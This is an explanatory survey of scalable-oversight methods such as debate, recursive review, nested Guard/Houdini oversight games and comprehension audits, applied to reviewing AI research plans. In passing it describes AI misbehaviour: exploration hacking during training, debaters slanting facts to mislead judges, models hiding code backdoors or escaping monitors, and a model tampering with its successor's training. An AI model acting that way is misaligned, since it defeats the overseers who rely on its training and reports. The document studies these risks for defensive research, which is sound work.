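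*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each claim is true. Alice must then choose a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one a person can judge. If neither can find the flaw, Bob can give cautious probabilities that Alice can't show to be wrong, and her argument fails.

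Code review works similarly. A reviewer who cannot find a bug can often still see where bugs are likely and ask for more tests. The programmer then has to provide enough evidence to overcome the reviewer's doubts.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion. An argument that needs 20 independent claims to be true has a probability of about 82% if each claim has a probability of 99% (0.99²⁰), but only about 36% if each has a probability of 95%. Few people could reliably tell 95% from 99% when judging a claim about a research plan, so an argument like this is unstable.

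The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. This is a cautious choice for an ethics reviewer, but it would block good plans whose designers couldn't find a more stable argument, such as one supported by several independent tests. The proof also covers only problems where the correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that can be checked with the help of human judgements, and many ethical disputes may not be like that. The July 2026 revision corrects an error that an earlier definition of stability had introduced into the main theorem.

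### What a safety case based on debate leaves out

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what a company would have to prove before relying on debate. They imagine a company using a slightly superhuman AI agent for its own AI research, after training it through debate to give correct answers. The company would have to show that:

1. the agent has learned to debate well
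2. an agent that debates well is nearly always right
3. it will stay that way while the company uses it
4. its remaining mistakes can't add up to a disaster.

Buhl and colleagues say that this argument isn't strong with current techniques. To establish the first claim, the company would have to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying successful strategies during training so that the training won't reinforce them. For example, it might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning of it. Nobody yet has a reliable way to rule this out. The second claim depends partly on the human judges. Their random mistakes should cancel out during training, but if they shared a bias, the debaters would learn to exploit it.

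Some correct judgements are also hard to defend step by step. Buhl and colleagues give research taste and research plans as likely examples. Drawing on hundreds of earlier experiments, a researcher may rightly suspect that a pilot result won't hold in a larger model, but be unable to turn that suspicion into an argument that a judge can check. In a debate, the judge could then dismiss the suspicion in favour of a neat argument for the plan.

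A debater can also make a false conclusion seem to follow by using a word in two senses. Alice might show that the trained model will be "honest", meaning that it tells no lies, and then argue that "honest" models give people the information they need. A judge who saw only one of these claims might accept it and wouldn't notice that the meaning had changed. Some forms of debate let the opponent expose such inconsistencies through cross-examination, but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

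The fourth claim limits the argument to settings where only many mistakes would cause serious harm. An ethics reviewer may not be in such a setting, since approving one plan could cause serious harm. The safety case also excludes questions that involve value judgements, so it doesn't cover deciding whether a plan's benefits justify its risks.

Debaters can mislead a judge without making false claims or causing a wrong verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a mathematical model in which one debater gives a long series of estimates and another can challenge any that are too far from the truth. The first debater can shift each estimate slightly without losing. The shifts can carry information about an unrelated matter, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In an ethics review, a debater might always choose the true facts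 that make its company look careful. The board could reach the right verdict on the honesty plan and still trust the company too much when reviewing its next plan. Holland and colleagues propose checking several rounds together for a consistent slant, which would take the judge more work.

### Trying debate on research plans

None of these experiments asked judges to assess a research plan or an ethical question. The closest evidence comes from TASTE, in which safety researchers discussed research proposals in pairs. Their most confident judgements matched other researchers' more often after the discussion. But both people in each pair were specialists, neither was trying to win, and nobody knew which proposals were better.

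Researchers could test directly whether debate helps by giving lay members of ethics boards a mix of sound plans and plans in which specialists had planted a serious flaw. Some members would read only the plan, others would also read the designer's defence, and a third group would read the plan, the defence and one critique. The critic would have to object to some of the sound plans too. Otherwise, members who rejected every plan the critic attacked would seem to have good judgement, when in practice they would let a mistaken or dishonest critic block useful research.

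Testing debate on questions of value would need a different design, because there may be no agreed right answer to score verdicts against. Researchers could give participants an agreed account of a plan's consequences and have two debaters argue about whether those consequences are acceptable. Other participants would read the same arguments with the speaking order reversed, or with the more polished style given to the other side. If the verdicts changed with the order or the style, the debate would be a poor guide to what participants valued.

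## Can a hard review be split into parts a reviewer can judge?

A debate tends to concentrate on one disputed point, and a reviewer who judges that point well may still know little about the rest of the plan. Recursive review is meant to cover the whole plan. The reviewer divides a hard question into easier ones, divides those again if necessary, and combines the answers. In some versions, AI systems that people have already checked help review the next, more capable system.

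### Building up from small questions

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a training method called iterated amplification. A person breaks a hard question into smaller ones, copies of an AI model answer these, and the person combines their answers into an answer to the original question. Developers then train the model to give that final answer directly. The improved model can handle harder sub-questions, so the person can repeat the process with harder questions.

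At first the model answers at random and the person does all the work. The model soon learns to answer simple questions, then questions that can be split into simple ones. At each stage it learns from a team made up of a person and several copies of the model. The team can be very inefficient, because it only has to do somewhat better than one copy alone.

Christiano and colleagues tested this on five computing puzzles. In one, the model had to work out where an item would end up after many repeats of the same shuffle. To find its place after 40 shuffles, you can ask where it is after 20, then where an item starting from there would be after 20 more. A simple program, rather than a person, split the questions. The model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers. Training used the splitting program between 6,000 and 24,000 times per puzzle, whereas ordinary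 training took tens of millions of correct answers.

Unlike a shuffle, a research plan has no exact rule for splitting the question. Christiano and colleagues say their experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks, such as choosing between two designs for a public transport system. A person could ask about usefulness, cost and risk, then divide cost into construction, maintenance and disruption. But combining the answers requires value judgements, such as how much risk to accept. Christiano and colleagues hope the model would learn these values from how people combine answers, though it would also learn people's mistakes.

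### Using each assistant to judge the next

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling, which applies the same idea to evaluation. People first train an AI assistant on a task they can judge themselves. The assistant then helps them judge a second system on a harder task, for example by summarising its work or checking details. People use these assisted judgements to train a reward model, which trains the second system. That system can then help them judge a third, and so on.

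Suppose people want to train an AI system to run experiments and write research papers. They would first train AI assistants to check whether the experiments were done correctly and whether the paper reports them accurately. Each check should be easier than writing the paper, and an assistant's report should be easier for people to judge than the paper. As the chain of assistants grows, people do a smaller share of the work and rely more on the assistants.

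The method assumes that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues point out that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer may be as hard as working it out. Asking for an explanation as well fixes this, because a good explanation is usually easier to check than to write. An ethics verdict is a yes or a no, so people training an AI reviewer this way should judge its reasons as well as its verdicts.

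The assistants also have to cover everything that matters. If nobody evaluates some aspect of the work, the new system may change it in any way that raises its score. In the honesty plan, for example, the test doesn't measure evasiveness. Leike and colleagues suggest having one AI system divide up the evaluation and another look for omissions, which helps only if the second system has enough knowledge to detect them. They leave open whether small mistakes by early assistants would lead to larger ones later.

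### Splitting the honesty plan

A reviewer of the honesty plan could divide the decision into eight questions.

| Question | How the reviewer could answer it | Expert judgement still needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the training code reward the score described in the plan? | Have a programmer compare them | Very little |
| Did the pilot model's score rise by more than chance variation? | Repeat the pilot several times | Very little |
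| Did the pilot model dodge more questions after training? | Count its evasive answers | Very little, once someone thinks to ask |
| Would a high score mean that the model is honest outside the test? | Compare its behaviour on other tests and in ordinary use | Yes |
| Will the full-sized model behave like the pilot model? | Look at how earlier results changed with size | Yes |
| How much harm would people suffer if they trusted a dishonest model? | Forecast who will use it and for what | Yes |
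| Is that risk acceptable? | Consult the people who would bear it | Mainly ethical judgement |
| Is an important question missing from this list? | Ask critics from different fields | Yes |

Splitting the plan helps with the first three questions, which a lay reviewer could hand to a programmer or an AI system and then spot-check the answers. The fourth can be split further. Someone could test the model on new questions, or compare its answers to prompts that do and don't suggest it is being graded. Each test would give a clear result, but the reviewer would still have to decide how well the results predict the model's behavior in millions of future conversations.

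Bowkis and colleagues make this objection to recursive methods in general. A reviewer might split a safety assessment until one part is the question of how relevant an experiment on a small model is to a larger one. Experts may disagree about that, and a wrong answer could undermine every conclusion that relies on the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting is still useful if people judge each part better than they would judge the whole, but they say how often this is true in alignment research is an open question.

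### What isolated judges miss

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried recursive splitting on long books. They used a version of GPT-3 that could read only a short passage at a time. It summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, until it had one summary of the whole book. People trained it by writing example summaries and choosing the better of two. They judged each summary only against the passage or summaries it was made from, so they didn't have to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that each judgement would have cost over 50 times as much if it had come from someone who had read the whole book.

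They tested the method on 40 popular books from 2020. Two people read each book and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% received a 5, but its summaries were on average much worse than those written by people. Whole-book summaries also got lower ratings than the summaries at any single step, because mistakes accumulated from step to step.

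The model made some mistakes because it saw a passage without its context. In a scene from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance, and the model reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worried that chapter summaries would leave out small details that matter a great deal together, such as hints of growing resentment. Splitting a research plan could cause the same problem. One part might mention that the honesty test ignores evasive answers, and another that the company will ask the trained model to report its own faults. Reviewers who each saw only one part might find nothing wrong.

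Current models can read a whole novel at once, so length is much less of an obstacle than it was in 2021. Lack of expertise is harder to overcome by splitting up the review, because a short extract from a technical argument may take as much knowledge to judge as the full argument.

Researchers at Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument if each of them saw only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a true or false claim about it, and supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations. A second expert chose quotations that undermined each step. A claim passed only if the judges found every step convincing.

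On 49 claims, accuracy was 55% when judges saw only the main claim, 65% when they also saw quotations, and 69% when other judges checked the smaller claims separately. But the researchers chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the results, and with other rules the last figure was as low as 55%. The chosen rules accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but they also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. An ethics board with the same error rates would stop nearly all the bad plans and more than half of the good ones.

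With a less strict rule, the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight cases the judges had failed to notice missing evidence. One claim was that Ebert was glad a film's political message had spread despite a ban in China. The smaller claims seemed to support this, but he was pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could reply only with quotations, which could not show that evidence was missing. Ought proposed letting critics explain their objections in their own words. An ethics board should allow this too, since a plan's most serious fault may be something it leaves out.

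Passing work between people also takes time. In one relay, each person worked briefly on a problem and then handed it on. A programmer who took part recalled sometimes spending ten minutes just reading what others had tried. The work went better when the previous person had left a clear next step.

### Reviewing the reviews

A board could ask for two critiques of a plan and judge those, instead of dividing the plan into parts. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) suggest that judging a critique is easier than writing one, just as checking work is often easier than producing it. If a critique is still too hard to judge, someone else can criticise it, and the reviewer can judge that criticism instead.

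Wen and colleagues tested this with 32 graduates and sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Two people answered a question and showed their working. Another person compared the two answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. A second-level critic then did the same after reading the original answers and two such critiques. Including those two answers and two critiques, the whole process takes about five times as much work as a single answer. Wen and colleagues therefore compared it with a majority vote among first-level critiques that took about the same total effort.

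| Subject | Single answer | Critique of answers | Critique of critiques | Majority vote of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 77.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at each level in every subject. But most of the second level's advantage disappears when it is compared with voting, except perhaps in mathematics, where it was still four percentage points ahead. There was no difference in Chinese. A board with a fixed budget might do almost as well by collecting several independent critiques and counting the votes.

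Wen and colleagues then had people judge the work of AI models that answered the questions better than they did. On one set of English questions, people working alone were right 34% of the time, and the smaller of two AI models was right 52% of the time. People who read that model's answers were right 59% of the time, and those who also read its critiques were right 67% of the time. Adding another level of AI critique lowered people's accuracy by one to three questions out of 64 in three of the four tests and raised it by five questions in the fourth.

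The people added something of their own, since they were more accurate than the AI model in six of the eight comparisons where both judged the same material. This is better than usual for people working with AI. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI systems together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better, which is discouraging for a reviewer who knows less than the designer.

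Wen and colleagues also left out every question that the AI model always answered correctly or always got wrong. This excluded the cases where all the model's answers share a mistake, which would be the most dangerous ones in a review. AI critics did badly on such cases in a separate test. When both answers were wrong, a small Qwen model found the right answer only 1.1% of the time, and a small Gemma model 13.6%. When only one answer was right, the Qwen model chose correctly 55.5% of the time.

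Those models date from 2024, and stronger ones may be better critics. Even so, reading more critiques mainly helps a reviewer choose between views someone has already put forward.

### A chain of guards

An organisation could also build a chain of reviewers, in which a trusted AI model reviews a slightly more capable one. If the new model passes, it becomes the trusted reviewer of the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight and estimates how often it would work.

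They treat each review as a game between a "Guard", which tries to prevent something harmful, and a "Houdini", which tries to get past it. Each model receives one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, using the Elo system from chess. If the ratings are *E*<sub>G</sub> and *E*<sub>H</sub>, the Guard's chance of winning is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>)

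Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance. If the Houdini's rating is 400 points higher, the chance is 1/11, or about 9%.

Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. They expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat until it could understand the game, then rise steadily with general ability, and level off once it had mastered the game. In noughts and crosses, for example, greater ability doesn't help once both sides play perfectly.

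They used four games. The last column gives the estimated chance that a chain of Guards, with the best number of steps, would succeed against a Houdini 400 points above the first Guard in general ability.

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers must identify a secret killer among them | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
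| Debate | A judge must choose the side that is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor must spot a hidden flaw in a program | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI system escaping from a fictional company | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly change | 9.4% |

The success rate for Debate is much higher than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Success generally falls further as the gap grows, and in Debate it levels off near 50%.

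Adding steps to the chain makes each review easier, because the Guard faces an opponent closer to its own level. But every review has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances for each review. Suppose both sides gain one point of skill for each point of general ability, and the total gap is 400 points. The best number of steps then depends on how much the game favours the Guard when the two sides have equal ability.

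| Guard's advantage at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| 300 points | 36.0% | 41.0% | 33.3% |
| 600 points | 76.0% | 82.6% | 80.3% |

In the middle row, for example, two steps of 200 points each leave the Guard 100 points ahead in each game. It wins each game with probability 0.64, so it wins both with probability 0.64², or about 0.41. When the Guard has no advantage, extra steps only add chances to fail. A chain of ethics reviewers would therefore help most if finding a flaw in a plan were much easier than hiding one.

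Backdoor Code is the closest of the four games to reviewing a research plan. The Houdini has to change a program so that it still passes the usual tests but gives a wrong answer on one chosen input. More capable Houdinis won more often because they produced more backdoors that worked, and those backdoors were no harder to detect. This is mildly encouraging for reviewers, although the games used models from 2025 or earlier.

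The percentages are poor forecasts for real reviews. Houdinis always try to deceive the Guard, but many designers would be honest. Engels and colleagues also tested only single reviews, then calculated the results for chains by assuming the steps are independent. If each reviewer helped train the next, an early mistake could make later ones more likely.

### When every check has to be right

The same multiplication applies within a single review. Suppose a decision depends on ten independent checks, each right 95% of the time. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To raise this to 95%, each check would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

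The effect of these errors on the verdict depends on how the board combines the checks. Suppose it approves a plan only if all ten come out clear, and each check is 95% accurate on both sound and faulty work. A sound plan then passes 60% of the time. A plan with one serious flaw, covered by one of the checks, passes only if that check misses the flaw and the other nine raise no false alarms, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or about 3%. Accumulated errors would therefore mostly block good plans, as in Ought's experiment. But if no check covers the flaw, the plan would pass 60% of the time, as often as a sound one.

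Splitting can be worthwhile even when errors accumulate. EleutherAI, a research group, gave GPT-3 sums with nested brackets. When the model worked through them in steps, it got 66% right with one level of nesting, 39% with two and 17% with three, compared with 15%, 4% and 2% when it answered directly.

A reviewer's mistakes also add up over many plans. Engels and colleagues describe this with a half-life, the time it takes for the chance of having avoided every failure to fall to 50%. If each review independently has a 5% chance of a disastrous mistake, the half-life is about 14 reviews.

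### When ten findings share one assumption

Some parts of a review are evidence to weigh, not steps that must all be right. Suppose a board thinks a new model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, odds of 1 to 1. It then receives ten research findings, each of which alone would double the odds of safety. If the findings are independent, the odds become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1, a probability of about 99.9%. If all ten rest on the same evidence, they count only once, and the odds are 2 to 1, or about 67%.

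Real findings will usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose all ten use the same method. If the method works, a safe model always gives a reassuring result and an unsafe one does so half the time. But there is a 10% chance that the method doesn't work and gives reassuring results regardless. The odds of safety after ten reassuring findings are then:

1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 9.9 to 1

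No number of further findings of the same kind from the designer could raise the odds above 10 to 1. A board would learn more from one study that used a different method, or from a study of whether the shared method works.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. Even if each paper is careful and its conclusions follow from its results, the overall assessment could still be badly overconfident. In the honesty plan, ten reassuring studies might all use a test that ignores evasive answers.

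Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing forms of recursive review and debate don't adequately handle dependence between the parts of a safety assessment. In a debate, the parts usually form a logical argument, so the conclusion follows if each step is right. In a safety assessment, each part gives a probability, and the reviewer has to know how the parts depend on one another. Some links are obvious, such as two papers using the same technique, but others may involve several papers and not show up when a reviewer compares them in pairs. The links can also change. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every study that had assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at once.

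### Ways to combine uncertain judgements

A board could draw a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that shows which findings depend on which assumptions and gives a probability for each. Bowkis and colleagues mention this technique, and people who write safety cases have already proposed using it. In the example with one shared method, the diagram would have a single box for the method with arrows to all ten findings, so doubt about the method would affect all of them. However, the diagram would leave out any link that nobody had noticed.

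Using fewer findings would make the links easier to follow. The board could ask an AI system to pick out the most important papers, but the board would have to trust the system's choice. Bowkis and colleagues propose having an AI agent produce a few new pieces of research that capture what a large body of work has found. Developers would score these on how well a second AI system could use them to predict the original conclusions. People could then study a handful of results closely instead of skimming hundreds. But if the original papers shared a mistake, the new ones could score well by repeating it.

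Bowkis and colleagues also call for new review methods designed for linked evidence. AI systems might help combine this evidence. Researchers could test how well they do it by asking them to forecast sets of related events and checking whether the forecasts account for the connections.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, offer a partial solution that doesn't require anyone to know how reviewers' errors are related. Several weak AI overseers score each action that a more capable system might take, and compare it with a cautious alternative such as doing nothing. The method adds up the differences in their scores to give a penalty, Δ, and chooses the action with the highest value of *U* − *λ*Δ. Here *U* is the capable system's own score for the action, and *λ* sets how cautious the method is. After each action, *λ* changes according to the result:

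new *λ* = old *λ* + *η*(*ℓ* − *α*)

The loss, *ℓ*, is 1 if the action caused harm and 0 if it didn't. *α* is the rate of harm people are willing to accept, and *η* sets the size of each adjustment. If *α* is 5%, one harmful action raises *λ* by as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. Overman and Bayati proved that the long-run rate of harm will not exceed *α*, even under hostile conditions, as long as enough caution eventually prevents harm. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the rates of harm were close to the targets.

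An ethics board could use a similar rule for small, frequent decisions, such as which routine experiments an AI agent may run without asking. The rule works only if the board learns after each decision whether harm occurred, and it limits only the average harm. It would help little with the honesty plan, because any harm might appear only after the model is released.

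## What can a reviewer do with a plan it cannot assess?

After splitting up a plan and reading critiques of it, a reviewer may still find a part that nobody on the board can judge. A human board can call in a consultant but, as Wentworth objected, recognising an expert takes some expertise. An AI reviewer has the same problem when two more capable systems give it opposite advice, though it can still look for evidence about the advisers.

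### Judging the designer instead of the plan

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can reasonably trust one of two rival experts more than the other. Another scientist could compare the experts' claims with their own opinion, but a novice has no opinion worth using. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, what third parties think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

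Most statements in a technical argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only specialists can judge them. A novice can seldom check such an argument step by step, but when two experts disagree, the novice may notice that one answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman treats this as a fallible sign of greater expertise. Speed and polish are much weaker signs, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have them too. When the designer is an AI, answering every objection is also a much less reliable sign, because an AI can produce a smooth reply to almost any objection.

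Agreement among many experts means little if they all follow the same leader. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers adopt whatever the guru believes. Copies of an AI model are even less independent of one another, so a thousand endorsements of a plan from them are barely better evidence than one. Agreement among models from different companies is better evidence, but these models often make the same mistakes too.

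Formal credentials are one kind of third-party opinion. They show that established experts were satisfied with someone's grasp of the field's methods and basic facts. Credentials work for people partly because someone who passes medical exams, for example, usually has related skills the exams don't cover. AI systems have more uneven abilities. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, planned chemistry experiments well but came last in TASTE.

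Reviewers can examine some of the interests behind a plan without understanding the research. They can usually find out who profits if the plan goes ahead, and whether the company trained the AI that designed it to win approval. The AI's own aims are much harder to discover.

Track records may be the most useful of the five for judging AI designers. Anyone may later be able to check a claim that only specialists can judge today. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, for instance, but anyone can look up on that date and see whether it happens. A board could ask an AI designer to predict the results of several hundred finished but unpublished experiments and count how many predictions are correct. No human expert could build such a record in an afternoon. But developers replace models every few months, so the record may come from an earlier model, and success on familiar kinds of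 experiment is weak evidence of success on a new kind.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that philosophers should give up on Goldman's question of how novices can work out which expert to believe, because novices who try won't reliably end up with a better justified judgement. Someone reading about a scientific dispute can suspend judgement, but if an ethics reviewer does so, the plan gets no verdict and doesn't go ahead.

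### Learning to talk with specialists

Goldman assumes that the novice has no time or ability to become an expert. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans describe a level between novice and expert called "interactional expertise", which is the ability to discuss a field fluently with its specialists without being able to do their work. People acquire it by spending a long time with the specialists.

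Collins and Evans tested the idea with imitation games, in which a judge questions two hidden people and tries to tell which one has a certain experience. Colour-blind people, who had heard others talk about colour all their lives, were good at passing as people with normal colour vision, but people without perfect pitch were bad at passing as people who had it. Collins, who had studied gravitational-wave physicists for years, took a similar test. Nine physicists compared his written answers about the field with those of a gravitational-wave physicist. Seven couldn't tell which answers were his, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

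A board member with this kind of knowledge might well ask how an honesty test scores evasive answers, since specialists argue about such things. The knowledge would take far less time to acquire than the ability to design honesty tests. But the games measured whether people could talk like specialists, not whether they could judge a plan. The difference matters particularly for AI reviewers, because language models learn from huge amounts of specialists' writing and can discuss most fields fluently, yet most of the models in TASTE did little better than guess. A human reviewer who spends months with the designers may also pick up their mistaken assumptions.

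### Accepting only what passes a check

A reviewer could also ignore how expert the designer sounds and rely on checks. Zhang and colleagues propose a procedure in which a person questions an AI system about a claim, and only the person's own checks count as evidence. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI system answers. The person rejects the claim if one check fails, or if time runs out before there is enough evidence.

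In their running example, an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser first lists every requirement, for example that no speaker has two sessions at once. The organiser then picks requirements at random and checks the schedule against the speakers' and rooms' records. If there are *J* requirements and at least one fails, each pick has at least a 1/*J* chance of finding a failure. Clarifying questions can guide the organiser but don't count towards acceptance.

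Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim would pass a check if the reviewer carried it out correctly, and let *c* be the lowest probability that the reviewer does so. The highest probability that a false claim passes is then:

*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

The reviewer starts with an evidence score of 1, divides it by *q̄* after each pass, and accepts the claim only if the score reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the highest risk the reviewer will take of accepting a false claim. If *δ* is 5%, the score has to reach 20. Zhang and colleagues proved that the chance of ever accepting a false claim is then at most *δ*, even if the AI system bases its answers on earlier questions. The checks needn't be independent, as long as a false claim's chance of passing each one is at most *q̄* whatever happened before it.

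If *q* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.98, for example, *q̄* is 0.51, so a false claim has at most a 51% chance of passing one check, a 3.5% chance of passing five (0.51⁵) and about a 0.1% chance of passing ten. But each extra check also gives a true claim another chance to fail. The table shows how many checks are needed to reduce *δ* to 5%. It assumes the reviewer makes no mistakes and an honest designer answers each question adequately 99% of the time.

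| Share of possible checks that a false claim would fail | Checks needed | Chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 95% |
| 25% | 11 | 90% |
| 10% | 29 | 75% |
| 1% | 299 | 5% |

Random checks therefore work well when a false claim would be wrong in many places, but they are nearly useless for finding a single flaw in a long list. If one requirement in 100 fails, checking all 100 once is quicker than making 299 random picks.

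Several small checks can also be safer than one big one. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways a person could check the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. One is to redo the whole multiplication, which would be conclusive if the person made no mistakes. The other is to run five quick random tests, each of which would catch a wrong answer at least half the time. Under their assumptions about human error, the full calculation could let through a wrong answer 6.2% of the time and the five tests only 3.3%. The result depends on those assumptions, because halving the assumed mental load of the full calculation lowered its error rate to 3.4%, which met their 5% target.

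This method suits some claims in the honesty plan. If the designer says that the pilot model gave no evasive answers, a reviewer could read 29 answers picked at random from the complete log. If 10% or more of the logged answers were evasive, the reviewer would have at least a 95% chance of seeing one. This works only if somebody thinks to look for evasion and can recognise it. The method can't check the claim that the full-sized model will be honest after release, because there is no list of future answers to sample. It also covers only statements that are definitely true or false, so it can't settle whether a risk is acceptable.

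Zhang and colleagues haven't yet tested the procedure with people. In their simulations, a second AI model acted as the reviewer. The answers this model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

### Requiring that someone understands the work

If the reviewer can't understand a plan, it may help to know whether anyone else does. This is no longer certain when AI systems do much of the research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that as of August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, meaning it did most of a task while a person supervised and approved the result. The paper also quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

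Bodkin and colleagues studied code review in open-source AI projects at 224 organisations to see whether people were paying less attention. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for changes that showed signs of AI use and by 54% for the others. People still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes without such signs, much as before. This is only indirect evidence that understanding has declined, because better code might explain part of the fall in comments, and open-source projects may differ from the leading companies.

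Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which resemble the oral examination for a doctorate. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and study it. They then question the people who directed the work and accepted its results, however much of it an AI system did. The session is held at short notice and might last 90 minutes. Those questioned may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or compose answers. No one person has to know everything, but someone must be able to answer questions about each important aspect.

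The standard varies with the subject:

| Level required | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and why the team made its main decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour |

The team can pass, pass with conditions, or fail, and a single critical gap causes a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work, including releases for internal use, until the team fixes the problem. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. The company may not punish individuals for a failure, since fear of punishment would encourage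 people to hide what they don't know.

Auditors can discover that a company is losing control of its work without examining all of it. If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance.

An ethics board could ask for such an audit before approving a plan. The honesty team would need to explain how the test scores evasive answers, because that is part of the design. But it wouldn't have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can fully explain that. The team could pass without knowing whether a high score will mean honesty after release. A team may also understand a harmful plan perfectly and want to carry it out anyway.

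Comprehension audits need auditors with as much technical knowledge as a specialist, so the board would still have to find experts it could trust. Few such people work outside the companies, and the companies currently decide whether to let them in. Nobody has tried these audits at a leading AI company, and Bodkin and colleagues call the audits' grading rules immature.

They also report that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, though a company might use debate or recursive review without publishing it. AI systems already check other AI systems' work in simpler ways. Bodkin and colleagues cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, who says the company is at a stage of AI adoption where automatic reviews are one of the main safeguards and people step in only for exceptions.

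### Refusing, or approving one stage at a time

A reviewer can refuse a plan it doesn't understand. This is reasonable when the possible harm is severe and irreversible, but as a general rule it would block the most original research, including safety research. Approving a small first stage may be better, if that stage can show whether the rest is safe.

Suppose a reviewer of the honesty plan, as before, wants *p*, the probability that the test measures honesty, to be above 0.8, and starts at 0.5. A safe trial on a small model gives a clean result for 90% of good plans and exposes 90% of bad ones. A clean result would raise *p* to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, enough to continue. If the trial exposed only 70% of bad plans, a clean result would raise *p* to just 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. The reviewer would then have to refuse whatever the trial showed, so there would be no reason to run it.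 With the other figures unchanged, the trial is worth running only if it exposes more than 77.5% of bad plans.

The board should write down beforehand which result would stop the project, because it is harder to refuse the last stage once a company has paid for the others. It also shouldn't assume an early stage is harmless just because the public can't use the model yet. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is still using a model internally. For example, a misaligned model might tamper with the training of its successor.

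A board making a long series of decisions could use Overman and Bayati's rule to set a cautious threshold and adjust it as results come in. The rule's guarantee about the long-run rate of harm assumes that a safe alternative, such as doing nothing, is always available and never causes harm. The overseers must also score every other option differently from the safe one, or even the most cautious threshold would not make the system choose it.

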